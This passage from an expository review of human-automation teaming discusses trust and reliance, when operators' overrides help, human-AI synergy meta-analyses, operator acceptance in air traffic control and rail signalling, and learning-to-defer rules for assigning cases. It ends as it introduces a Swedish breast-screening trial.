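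These results fit the hypothesis badly. Students who had trained with the worse system rated their trust in it at 2.53 on average on a five-point scale, while the students as a group rated their trust in themselves at 3.48. According to the hypothesis, they should therefore have worked by hand. Confidence in their own unaided work also did not detectably correlate with how much they later followed the cues.

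Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat such a system as a teammate, feeling that they should take some of its advice, because it is there to help, but also contribute something themselves, because the task is theirs. People treat human advisers similarly. In an experiment that Wiczorek and Meyer cite, experts accepted about 20 per cent of the advice from novices, and even novices took no more than 40 per cent of what others advised. If this explanation is right, telling operators plainly who is responsible for which decision may do more than trying to adjust their trust.

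The students had unusually good conditions for learning because they received immediate, correct feedback after every decision. An operator who overrides a diagnosis in a control room may wait days to find out whether the override was right. If the repair crew replaces both suspect parts, the operator may never find out.

In a recent experiment with AI, self-confidence also played a smaller role than in the original hypothesis. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Each time, people either accepted the assistant's output or acted on their own, depending mainly on how accurate they believed it was. The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. According to the abstract, higher confidence reduced reliance among people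 with the same beliefs, but according to the introduction, confidence did not predict reliance once the analysis took beliefs into account.

The participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, even though the assistant's accuracy differed between tasks. Those who rated its accuracy 10 points higher than others did at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. During the next task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. A hospital that uses one assistant for staff rotas and drug doses should therefore expect its success with rotas to affect how readily nurses accept the doses it suggests.

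### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The field takes its terms for inappropriate reliance from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. The students with the worse system showed misuse, and those with the better system and no feedback showed disuse. Because the same kind of people made both errors on the same task, a general liking or dislike of machines can't explain either one.

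Designers can cause disuse, though operators often get the blame. According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause is false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1 per cent of normal checks. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, then 10,000 checks include 10 faults and produce about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. An operator who responds slowly to this alarm has correctly learned that it is usually false, and urging them to trust it will not make it more accurate.

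Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for cases when designers and managers automate functions without regard to the effect on human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, much as it does under leftover allocation. They argue that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to other information, even when that information is correct. It can lead operators to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem that the machine did not report. In one study, pilots received an incorrect automated alert to shut down an engine. All of them did so, although they said in an interview that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Operators' predictions of their own behaviour are therefore weak evidence of how they will respond to an alert.

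Automation bias overlaps with complacency. A complacent nurse approves a dose without looking at the patient's chart, while a nurse with automation bias may see that the chart contradicts the pump and approve the dose anyway. Requiring nurses to open the chart would help with complacency but not necessarily with automation bias.

### When an override helps

Whether an operator relies too much or too little on automation depends on how their overrides change the results. Suppose diagnostic software in a control room is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an operator reviews every diagnosis. The operator's overrides correct 30 of the software's 50 errors but change 20 of its right answers to wrong ones. The pair is right in 950 + 30 − 20 = 960 cases.

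An operator working with the software outperforms the software alone only if the operator corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the software gets 950 diagnoses right and the operator changes 50 of its answers, correcting 20 errors but replacing 30 right answers with wrong ones. The total then falls to 940. A manager who knows only that the operator changed 50 diagnoses cannot tell whether the changes helped.

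More generally, let *a* be the software's accuracy, *e* the share of its errors that the operator corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that the operator spoils. The accuracy of the pair is

P = a + (1 − a) × e − a × s

In the example, the operator corrects 60 per cent of the system's errors and wrongly changes 2.1 per cent of its right answers. Because there are 19 times as many right answers as errors, the net gain is smaller than those percentages suggest.

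The margin disappears as the software improves. Suppose an update makes it right in 990 cases, and the operator still corrects the same share of errors and spoils the same share of right answers. The overrides now fix 6 errors and spoil about 21 right answers. The pair is then right in about 975 cases, which is worse than the software alone, although the same operator improved on the old software's results. Overrides do more harm than good once the software's accuracy passes about 96.6 per cent. In practice the threshold might be lower, because an update may remove the obvious errors, which the operator was catching, and leave the obscure ones.

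Operators can do better than this by overriding only when they have information that the software lacks, for example that a technician has disconnected a sensor. Such overrides can stay useful however accurate the software becomes, whereas those based on the operator's own reading of the same data lose value as the software's analysis improves.

Counting cases also treats all errors as equally bad. If a spoiled answer does twice as much harm as a corrected error would have done, the 20 spoiled answers outweigh the 30 corrections. If the corrected errors would have done more harm than the spoiled answers, a pair that is less accurate than the software alone can still be safer.

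### Whether pairs beat the better partner

Anyone who compares the pair's score only with the operator's can easily miss the harm that overrides do. Suppose the operator alone would get 900 of the 1,000 cases right, the pair gets 930, and the software alone would get 950. The software has helped the operator, but the pair still does worse than the software alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for pairs that beat the operator alone and reserve "synergy" for pairs that beat both partners working alone.

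Their meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. The differences are given as Hedges' *g*, measured in standard deviations, and a negative value means the pair did worse.

| The pair compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
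| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creating content | 0.19 (not significant) |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better partner alone. This comparison is slightly biased against the pairs, because luck is more likely to have inflated the higher of two measured scores. Luck might explain some of the overall deficit, but probably not the gap of half a standard deviation when the AI was better than the person.

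One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows how much the pair's performance depends on the person. The researchers used the same design, and an AI with the same accuracy, for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. People had as many chances in one task as in the other to correct the AI, or to overrule it when it was right, yet the pair did 17 points better than the AI with the birds and 4 points worse with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI. These results fit that explanation well, though two tasks cannot prove it.

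The meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence in each answer. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (0.22), but too uncertain to count as evidence.

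*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments behind these findings predate frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Newer evidence mostly shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By late October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better partner working alone (*g* = −0.35). That deficit looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

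Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI working alone. The other results show whether AI helps people but not whether people help AI, which an organisation also needs to know before it pays someone to check the machine's work. The analysis is also weaker because only 30 papers were checked at each stage of the agents' work, and because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear and so tend to cover models that have already been replaced.

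The 2026 analysis has more encouraging results on dividing the work. Pairs compared better with both people alone and the better partner alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations, which had made no significant difference in the earlier meta-analysis, were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as hypotheses to test, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways too.

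*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a clear exception to the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly by itself, which was better than the average person, and people working with it did better still. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, answered only 39 per cent correctly, yet people who used it did better than people alone. Users improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. A conversation may help someone think a problem through in a way that a red or green cue cannot.

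GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more accurate. As the override example showed, when a model makes fewer errors, people have fewer to correct and are more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. People may still improve the results where they have information that the model lacks, but an organisation cannot assume that a gain measured with an old model will persist after the next update.

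Using the better partner alone is not always possible, because law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. A hospital that must have a doctor approve every treatment can reasonably ask only whether the AI improves the doctor's performance, and on average it does. But the hospital should then justify the doctor's approval on grounds of safety or law, and not claim without testing that the approval makes decisions more accurate.

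### Predicting results from trust

Surveys of operators' trust can support only weak predictions of how a new system will perform, though organisations often use them for that purpose. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, trust after training correlated at 0.31 with how far students later followed the green cues, and had no significant correlation with how far they followed the red ones. Jieun Lee also found a correlation of 0.31, between trust in the pump and time spent in automatic mode. With a correlation of that size, two measures share about 10 per cent of their variation. Muir and Moray's correlation was high, so the link can be stronger in some settings, but the later figures are too low for a manager to predict what an individual operator will do.

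Even these modest figures may overstate the influence of trust on reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer pooled students who had a good system with students who had a bad one. Those with the good system had reason both to trust its cues more and to follow them more, which would produce a correlation even if trust itself had no influence. Jieun Lee's figure comes from 324 runs by only nine people, most of whom never changed mode, so it may mostly reflect differences between people who preferred the automation and people who preferred to work by hand.

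The effect of reliance on performance is even less predictable, because its direction depends on whether the operator or the system is better at the task. Following the cues more closely would have helped every student with the better system and harmed most of those with the worse one. Trust correlated at 0.32 with the pair's sensitivity in that experiment, but pooling the good and bad systems affects this figure too. In the pasteurisation replication, trust correlated at only 0.18 with the plant's score, but nearly all the scores were high, which left little variation for trust to predict.

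An organisation can learn more if it records the system's original recommendation, the operator's action and the eventual outcome. It can then count how often operators corrected wrong recommendations or spoiled right ones, and compare the pair's results with what the system would have achieved alone. The comparison is harder where no single answer is right. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) examines software that advises power-grid operators on how to prepare for the loss of a piece of equipment, where several plans may all keep the grid running. The researchers scored each plan by how long it took, how many changes it made to the grid and how far it left equipment outside its operating limits, and they measured trust separately with a questionnaire. They tried the method on one operator, which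 shows that a control room could collect such data but not whether the advice improved the plans.

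## Acceptance: why operators refuse or welcome a capable system

Acceptance is an operator's willingness to have a system in their work. It differs from reliance, since operators may have to use a system every day and still not want it. It also differs from trust, since a nurse may trust a drug pump but oppose it for taking away a skilled part of the job. Theis and colleagues treat trust as one influence on acceptance, alongside usefulness, ease of use, social influence, fit with existing practices, perceived risk and anxiety.

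Accepting a piece of advice also differs from accepting the system that gives it, as Westin (2017) points out in *Strategic Conformance*, a dissertation on air traffic control. Suppose a control centre installs software that detects when two aircraft will pass too close and recommends a turn for one of them. A controller can reject one turn and still want the software, or approve every turn and want it removed. Westin notes that nobody had shown that the two kinds of acceptance are correlated. Most experiments count how often people accept advice, but an employer usually wants to know whether staff will accept the system.

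### The technology acceptance model

The most widely used account of acceptance is the technology acceptance model, which comes from research on information systems. It starts from two beliefs, perceived usefulness (how far people think the technology will improve their performance) and perceived ease of use (how little effort they expect it to take). These beliefs shape people's attitude to using the technology, the attitude shapes their intention to use it, and the intention leads to use. Other influences, such as the technology's features or colleagues' opinions, affect use through the two beliefs.

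Later versions for automation add trust and compatibility, which is how well a system fits the user's values, experience and needs. They also add feedback, because using a system changes what people believe about it.

The model assumes that people choose whether to use the technology, but in critical organisations the employer usually chooses for them. If all 100 controllers at a centre must use new software, the keenest and the most hostile will have the same record of use, so their intentions cannot predict it. Acceptance instead affects how they use the software. Westin describes an American tool for detecting conflicts between aircraft. Its advice often arrived after controllers had already seen the conflict, and they used it mainly to replace the strips on which they kept flight details and to amend routes. A manager who counted log-ins would have wrongly concluded that controllers had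 accepted it as a conflict detector.

When operators must use a system, researchers can learn more from the choices operators still have, such as rejecting a recommendation or acting before the machine does.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested whether air traffic controllers reject advice because it comes from a machine. They recorded each controller's own solutions and presented them as the machine's, so that the advice would be something the controller ought to agree with. The experiment, a chapter of Westin's dissertation, involved 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland. Twelve handled traffic flying between airports, three were finishing their training for that work and one worked in a tower.

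The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulated scenes, changing the heading or speed of an aircraft. About two weeks later they faced the same scenes with an automated adviser. Half its recommendations repeated the controller's own solution, and half were a colleague's different but workable one. The researchers had rotated the airspace and renamed its entry and exit points, and the controllers reported that they did not recognise their own solutions. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation. The researchers told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

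| Source of the advice | Shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's own earlier solution | 256 | 192 (75.0%) | 64 (25.0%) |
| A colleague's solution | 256 | 145 (56.6%) | 111 (43.4%) |

Controllers clearly preferred their own solutions, and they responded to them about a second faster. Yet they still rejected a quarter of them.

Traffic level affected acceptance almost as much as whose solution was offered. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in busy scenes and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. The researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. The busy and quiet scenes also contained different conflicts, which may explain some of the gap. In either case, a manager should not treat a high acceptance rate during the rush hour as approval.

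It made no detectable difference whether the software waited for consent or went ahead when the 15 seconds ran out. Controllers usually answered within about six seconds, so they seldom saw what the software did at the deadline.

Controllers may reject their own earlier solutions when a machine suggests them because people do not always solve the same problem in the same way. If a controller working by hand would choose a different solution one time in four, that variation alone would explain a 25 per cent rejection rate. Only a higher rate would suggest bias against machines.

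Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined this variation in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine in training. Each resolved the same crossing conflict four times by hand. Seven always steered one aircraft behind the other, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. Controllers were less consistent about details such as whether to turn left or right. A replayed solution specifies those details too, so a controller could reject it without objecting to automation.

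The researchers also tested for bias directly. In one session, they told the five experienced controllers that the advice came from another controller, and in another session that it came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, so acceptance could differ very little between the sessions, and some said that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. That suggests a mild prejudice against automation in their opinions, but five people are too few to show whether it affects behaviour.

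The nine trainee controllers accepted 14 of 18 recommendations that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A machine that works like its operator

Strategic conformance is how closely a machine's way of solving problems matches the individual operator's. It covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it, although an operator can infer the machine's reasoning only from its recommendations. Westin and colleagues propose it as a way to win operators' acceptance when a system is new.

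Kirwan and Flynn reviewed arguments about basing software on controllers' strategies and listed two objections, that the software would have no advantage over the controller and that it would make the same mistakes. Westin largely accepts the point about quality and does not expect the solutions to be better than the controller's own. The hope is that controllers will decide faster, have less to work out and use the system at all. Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice close to the operator's own style and gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows.

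The objection is strongest where the software serves as a second opinion. Suppose a controller overlooks a third aircraft in one conflict out of 100. Software that copies the controller would miss it too and suggest the familiar turn, which the controller would quickly approve. An independent system would usually suggest something different, prompting the controller to look again. Designers can avoid much of this problem by copying only the operator's preferences among safe solutions. The software could learn that a controller likes to turn one aircraft behind the other, while still checking each turn against all the other traffic.

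Personalised advice can also make it harder for controllers to hand traffic over to one another, because they need to understand what a colleague has done and may struggle if each one's software encourages a personal style. Westin also warns that matching advice to the operator can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how well the system performs. An employer who plans to change the advice gradually should therefore tell the operators.

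A later experiment shows that controllers do not always prefer their own style. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data from 32. The advice matched the individual's style, matched the group's style or came from an optimising program that ignored controllers' preferences. Controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with their personal advice in one Italian scene, but preferred the personal advice in one Swedish scene.

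The distance between the aircraft probably explains much of this reversal. The simulated conflicts involved aircraft at the same altitude, which controllers must normally keep at least 5 nautical miles apart. The optimised advice aimed for 6.6 miles in the Italian scene and 10.5 in the Swedish one. Controllers whose usual margin was closer to the program's tended to respond more favourably. The personal advice was also an imperfect copy, because the researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller and had to construct the advice from patterns in earlier solutions. They suggest letting controllers adjust the separation margin while the system optimises the rest, which would be much simpler than imitating a whole style of work.

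### Signallers who intervene and signallers who don't

Laboratory experiments show how operators react to an unfamiliar advisory system over a few hours. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied signallers who had worked with automation for at least five years. Automatic Route Setting, used on parts of the British railway, sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which trains go first when some are late. Signallers monitor it and can set a route before it does or stop it from acting on a stretch of track. They rarely switch it off altogether, but they often intervene.

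The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes, always at the same time of day, and recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring and 9 per cent intervening, but the share spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent between individuals. Each signaller also rated 19 statements about the automation, such as "I understand how ARS works".

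To allow for differences in traffic, the researchers compared signallers with others at the same workstation. They then compared the eight who intervened least with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least reported more overall trust in the automation and a better understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also gave higher ratings on single questions about its feedback, predictability and reliability, and about their faith in it. Ratings of the automation's competence did not differ significantly between the groups.

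Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than competence for experienced operators of real systems. The result is valuable because the participants were working signallers, but it does not show that competence is unimportant. The signallers all agreed that the automation worked well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. Because they judged its competence alike, competence cannot explain why some intervene more than others, even if it matters to all of them.

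The differences between the groups are also uncertain. Comparing 19 statements across three activities means 57 tests, of which about three would look significant by chance. Nine did, so there is probably a real pattern, but any single result could be a fluke. Signallers also rated their own understanding, which nobody tested, so those who like the automation may simply feel that they understand it. The feedback question gives some reason to suspect this, because signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that the automation gives explicit information about its intentions, even though it does not show which route it will set next.

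An employer could test whether understanding the automation makes signallers more likely to accept it by teaching a randomly chosen group how it sets its priorities, then testing what they learned. If understanding does increase acceptance, that group should make fewer unnecessary interventions than untaught signallers, while still stepping in when the automation is about to make a bad choice.

### Wanting control that nobody can use

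Unlike signallers, who can intervene at any moment, operators of an underwater vehicle beneath Arctic ice may have no way to reach it. In *Trust your MUM*, a German Aerospace Center study, Schmitz and Braun (2025) examined how potential operators feel about that. The Large Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM) is a planned vehicle that would work on its own for long periods. Between November 2022 and March 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 people from fields such as marine research, offshore energy and ship safety.

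The interviewees saw clear advantages in a vehicle that could reach places people and cabled robots cannot, and take over dull or dangerous work. Some people could then work on shore, close to their families. Before they would trust the vehicle, the interviewees wanted backup systems, test evidence, decisions they could follow and a supplier who would respond when called.

Many of them also wanted to be able to step in at any time, though some recognised that this would defeat the purpose of the vehicle. One argued that anyone who wants constant control can keep using robots on a cable. Another thought the operator should be able to override the machine even if that destroyed it.

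Schmitz and Braun explain this conflict by separating actual control from perceived control, the feeling of being able to influence what the vehicle does. One interviewee wanted an emergency stop and the option to intervene at all times. The same person described sending the vehicle out of communication range and still feeling in control, because sending it was their own decision. But some interviewees regarded even a warning from the machine as interference in human decisions. People may therefore accept a loss of actual control more easily if they decide when it begins.

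This idea is plausible, but it rests on a small sample of people talking about a vehicle they had never used. Perceived control can also mislead, since a stop button that cannot work under the ice might reassure operators without making anyone safer. Designers could instead let operators make real decisions before launch, such as where the vehicle may go, how much risk it may take and what should make it turn back.

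### What workers want to hand over

The underwater study asked people about a single machine, whereas *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked American workers about the tasks in their own jobs. It surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025, covering 844 tasks that can be done on a computer. Workers considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their jobs, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task if it could do it completely. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how far AI could already do each task, with at least two experts per task.

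Workers favoured automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks, giving each an average rating above 3. The most common reason, chosen in 69 per cent of favourable answers, was to free time for more valuable work. Average ratings were rarely strong in either direction, with only 7 per cent of tasks at 4 or more and 6 per cent at 2 or less.

Combining the two sets of ratings puts each task in one of four zones.

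| | Experts rate AI as capable | Experts rate AI as not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want automation | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| Workers don't want automation | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

The two groups' views often differed. Shao and colleagues report that workers generally preferred more human involvement, and that in 45.2 per cent of occupations they most often wanted an equal partnership between person and AI. Developers were not following workers' wishes closely either. The researchers matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks they would automate, and 41 per cent of the matches fell in the two zones where workers did not want automation.

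Some of the mismatch may come from the expert ratings. Agreement between experts was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The ratings also date from early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since, which moves tasks from the right-hand column of the table to the left. Unless workers' wishes have also changed, AI can now do more of the tasks that workers want to keep.

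The survey covers office tasks far better than control rooms, so its percentages do not apply to signallers or controllers. Its main question, which has people imagine an AI that can do the whole task, is still useful in any setting because it helps to separate doubts about the machine from objections to losing the work.

### Skill, interesting work and professional standing

Operators who object to losing the work may be worried about losing the skill they need when the automation fails, a risk Bainbridge warned about. A controller who refuses advice in quiet traffic to stay in practice may be protecting the centre's ability to recover from a failure. The employer can test whether the software erodes skill by staging failures and comparing how well controllers who have used it for different lengths of time handle them.

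Automation can also take the interesting part of a job and leave the rest. The British signallers spent about half their time just watching, and they thought the automation performed badly during disruption, when they most needed help. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, 28 per cent of workers expressed worries or other negative feelings when describing how they might use AI. Of these, 45 per cent did not trust its accuracy or abilities, 23 per cent feared for their jobs and 16 per cent missed human qualities in it. This last group spoke of losing the human touch, creative control and their say in decisions. But automation can also improve a job, depending largely on which tasks the operator keeps. The people interviewed about the underwater vehicle expected it to do so by letting people leave dangerous work at sea.

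Using a machine can also harm a professional's reputation. Westin and colleagues cite an experiment by Arkes and others in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who seemed to use a computerised decision aid. A doctor who worries that using an aid will look less competent to patients may therefore be right, even if the aid improves the diagnosis. Better software would not remove that worry, but the hospital could help by explaining to patients why its doctors use the aid.

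Of these three reasons, loss of skill affects safety most directly. Dull work and lower standing have little to do with how well the machine performs, but an organisation that ignores them may struggle to recruit and keep the experts who must take over from the machine.

### Whether refusal is bias or information

Managers cannot tell from the number of rejections alone whether operators are prejudiced against a system or have noticed something wrong with its advice. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad, and controllers reject 200, including 40 of the bad ones. A rejection is then a strong warning sign, because 20 per cent of the rejected recommendations were bad, compared with about 1 per cent of the accepted ones. This is true even though four out of five rejected recommendations were good, which could look like prejudice. If only 10 of the 200 rejected recommendations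 had been bad, the share would be 5 per cent, the same as in the whole set, and a rejection would give managers no information about the quality of the advice.

An employer can run this test by having experts judge a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations without knowing which were accepted. The experiment with the Irish controllers could not test this because all the advice was workable by design. The controllers' rejections could show their preferences, but not how well they could spot dangerous advice.

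The experiment in Italy and Sweden offers some evidence that controllers responded to the content of the advice. The researchers varied how much the display revealed about it, from a simple line to a written explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft. More information did not make controllers more willing to accept the advice overall. Those whose preferred margin was close to the program's generally became more favourable or stayed the same, while the others tended to become less favourable. Simple dislike of machines would not produce that pattern, but the groups were small and many of the differences were not significant, so the evidence against prejudice is modest.

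Operators may have a good reason to reject advice even when it is safe, because it doesn't match how they prefer to work. If a controller wants 8 miles between aircraft and the software's advice leaves 6.6, the controller is right that the advice leaves a smaller margin than they want, but the software is not wrong. The centre then has to decide whether the wider margin is worth the longer detour.

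For objections to the system as a whole, an employer can follow Shao and colleagues in asking operators whether they would want the system if it never made a mistake. Those who say yes are objecting to its performance, and the employer should ask them where it fails. A lower error rate will not persuade those who say no, so the employer would have to offer them a different division of the work. For example, controllers could keep resolving conflicts themselves, with the software only warning them about turns that would create a new one.

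## Assigning work case by case and moment by moment

A hospital can send each scan to either software or a radiologist, depending on which is likely to read it better. Controlling trains or aircraft is harder to divide into cases, but an organisation can reassign tasks during a shift, for example by having software take over a task when the operator is overloaded. Both approaches need a rule for assigning the work, and the results depend heavily on how good that rule is.

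### The rule for a single case

To find the expected loss on a case, multiply the harm each possible error would do by the chance of that error, and add up the results. A person's time also has a cost, since a radiologist who is reading one scan cannot read another. The organisation should therefore send a case *x* to the machine when

L(machine, x) < L(person, x) + c

Here *L* is the expected loss and *c* is the cost of the person's time, in the same units. Otherwise the person should take the case.

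Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 700 easy and 300 hard. The software gets 1 per cent of the easy scans and 20 per cent of the hard ones wrong. A radiologist gets 8 per cent of each kind wrong, and all errors are equally bad.

| | Errors on easy scans | Errors on hard scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| Radiologist alone | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Software reads easy scans, radiologist reads hard ones | 7 | 24 | 31 |

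The split makes fewer than half as many errors as the software alone, and the radiologist reads only 300 scans.

Scans that are hard for software are often hard for people too. If the radiologist errs on 15 per cent of the hard scans, the split produces 7 + 45 = 52 errors. A radiologist who errs on 15 per cent of hard scans and 5 per cent of easy ones still makes 80 errors when reading all 1,000 scans, so the hospital cannot tell from the overall error rate whether to expect 31 errors or 52 from the split. The hospital has to measure how well radiologists do on the kind of scan that the software would pass to them.

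The radiologist's readings also prevent fewer errors in the second case. If the radiologist misreads 8 per cent of hard scans, 300 readings prevent 36 of the software's errors, or one for about every 8 readings. At 15 per cent, they prevent 15, or one for every 20.

The example also assumes that the software can identify the hard scans. Suppose it classifies 60 of the 300 hard scans as easy and keeps them. If it errs on 20 per cent of those, as it does on hard scans generally, the total rises from 31 errors to about 38. But those 60 may be exactly the hard scans it gets wrong, in which case the split makes about 86 errors, more than either the software or the radiologist alone. A system that assigns cases therefore has to be good at identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, as well as making few errors.

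### Learning to defer

A designer could have the software pass on every case in which its confidence is low. That ignores half of the rule, because the person may be no better on those cases. In *learning to defer*, a system learns from past cases both how to answer and when to leave the answer to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions for this. A classifier proposes an answer, and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The training data contain the correct answer to each case and the answer that the expert gave. The loss on each case is

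loss = (1 − r) × (classifier's loss) + r × (expert's loss)

where *r* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. If all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier.

A computer cannot easily minimise a count of errors, because a small adjustment to the system usually changes none of its decisions. Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smoother measure that in effect treats "defer" as one more possible answer, which is correct whenever the expert was right. They prove that this measure is consistent, meaning that the system that does best on it also makes the fewest errors. The proof assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, which a hospital does not have.

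Training the two functions together lets the classifier concentrate on cases that the expert handles badly. The expert may also know things that the classifier does not, as *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out, and can then outperform even the best possible classifier. For instance, a radiologist who has read the patient's notes may know that a shadow on the X-ray is an old scar.

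A system trained on an expert's past answers can go wrong if the expert changes, a problem researchers have begun to address. The experiments in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) include a setting where experts are not always available and their accuracy can drift between perfect and random. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) has the system consider the work a person has already done, and sets upper and lower limits on that person's workload. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), deferred cases wait in a queue for experts with limited capacity. The cost *c* in the rule then depends on how many cases are already waiting, so a scan that would go to a radiologist when the queue is short might stay with the software when it is long.

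### Taking the operator's load into account

People usually make more mistakes when they have more to do in the same time, so each case a system refers to an operator can make the operator slightly worse at the others. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out how to refer cases when this happens. Their method defines load as the number of cases the machine refers from a batch, not how tired or busy the operator feels.

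Their test used a simulated radar screen, on which each object was either hostile or harmless. Missing a hostile object cost 12 points and a false alarm cost 8. Suppose the machine puts the chance that an object is hostile at 40 per cent. Calling it harmless has an expected cost of 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points, and calling it hostile costs 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the machine can do no better than 4.8. A person who correctly follows the decision procedure in the experiment catches 87 per cent of hostile objects and raises a false alarm on 4.6 per cent of harmless ones. That person's expected cost is

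0.4 × 0.13 × 12 + 0.6 × 0.046 × 8 ≈ 0.8

Referring the object therefore reduces the expected loss by about 4.0 points, which is its *referral index*. For an object with a 2 per cent chance of being hostile, the expected loss is 0.24 if the machine handles it and about 0.39 if the person does, so the machine should keep it.

The index falls as the load rises. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model described their participants fairly well. It assumes that a person can properly check about ten objects in two minutes and that the system settles the rest at random. With 15 referred objects, the saving on the uncertain object falls from about 4.0 points to 2.6. For each possible load, the method picks the objects with the highest indices and adds up their savings. It then chooses the load with the largest total.

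In the first experiment, the researchers measured people's error rates at loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. They discarded data from 10 of the 28 participants because those people completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks. The error rates therefore describe people who coped with the load, and probably understate how much it harms performance.

A second experiment, with 14 valid participants, compared the method with a policy that always referred seven objects chosen at random. The new method had a significantly lower cost. The researchers had also taken load into account when they settled on seven objects, so the gain shows the value of choosing the right objects more than the value of adjusting the load. In their simulations, a version that chose the objects carefully but kept the load constant did almost as well as the full method. An organisation could therefore probably get most of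 the benefit while giving its operators a steady amount of work.

### Breast screening: how many radiologists per scan

The largest test of assigning work case by case comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*) used an AI system called Transpara to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, Transpara scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the group.

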